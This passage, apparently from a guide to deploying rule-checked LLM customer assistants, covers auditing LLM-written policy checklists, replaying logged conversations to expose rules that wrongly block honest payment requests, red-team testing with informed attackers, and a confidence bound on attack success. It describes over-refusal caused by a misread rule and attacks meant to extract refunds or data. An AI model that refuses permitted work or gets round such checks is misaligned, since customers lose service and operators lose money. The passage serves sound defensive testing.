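Some of these remaining risks are acceptable. If a customer persuades the assistant to name a cheaper shop, the business loses a sale, but a filter to catch every such answer would probably annoy too many people to be worthwhile.

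Before deploying the rules, somebody should check every requirement in the original policy against the rules, and every rule against the policy. Kang and colleagues did this by hand for PolicyGuard's checklist, which a language model had written. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklist covered 34 exactly and 8 partly, and omitted one, a ban on changing cabin after the passenger has flown part of the trip. It also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. A second language model had already reviewed the checklist without catching these errors.

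Old conversations can help identify rules that refuse honest customers. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules on recorded conversations and examined those in which the agent had completed the task. For a phone company, the system had misread an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and produced a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. The replay showed that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 such requests. The automatic checks had missed the error because the rule's structure was valid.

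Next, the operator should give a tester the full prompt and a description of every check, and ask them to get the assistant to do something the rules are meant to prevent. The tester needs several attempts and should see the assistant's replies, as a real attacker would. The test should count the money paid or the data disclosed rather than missing refusals, which may be harmless. Repeating the test with someone who hasn't seen the rules would show how much the shop stands to lose from a leak.

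A clean result doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 144 informed attacks on NOMOS's banking rules, that is about 2%, and somewhat more if similar cases tend to fail together. This figure applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried. The shop may accept 2% for a £50 refund, but a bank moving thousands of pounds should test much more.

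The operator should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, even if the rules stay the same. When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemma with Llama under the same banking rules, the gate still blocked every payment to the attacker, but money went to the wrong known payee in 7.9% of cases, up from 2.8%.
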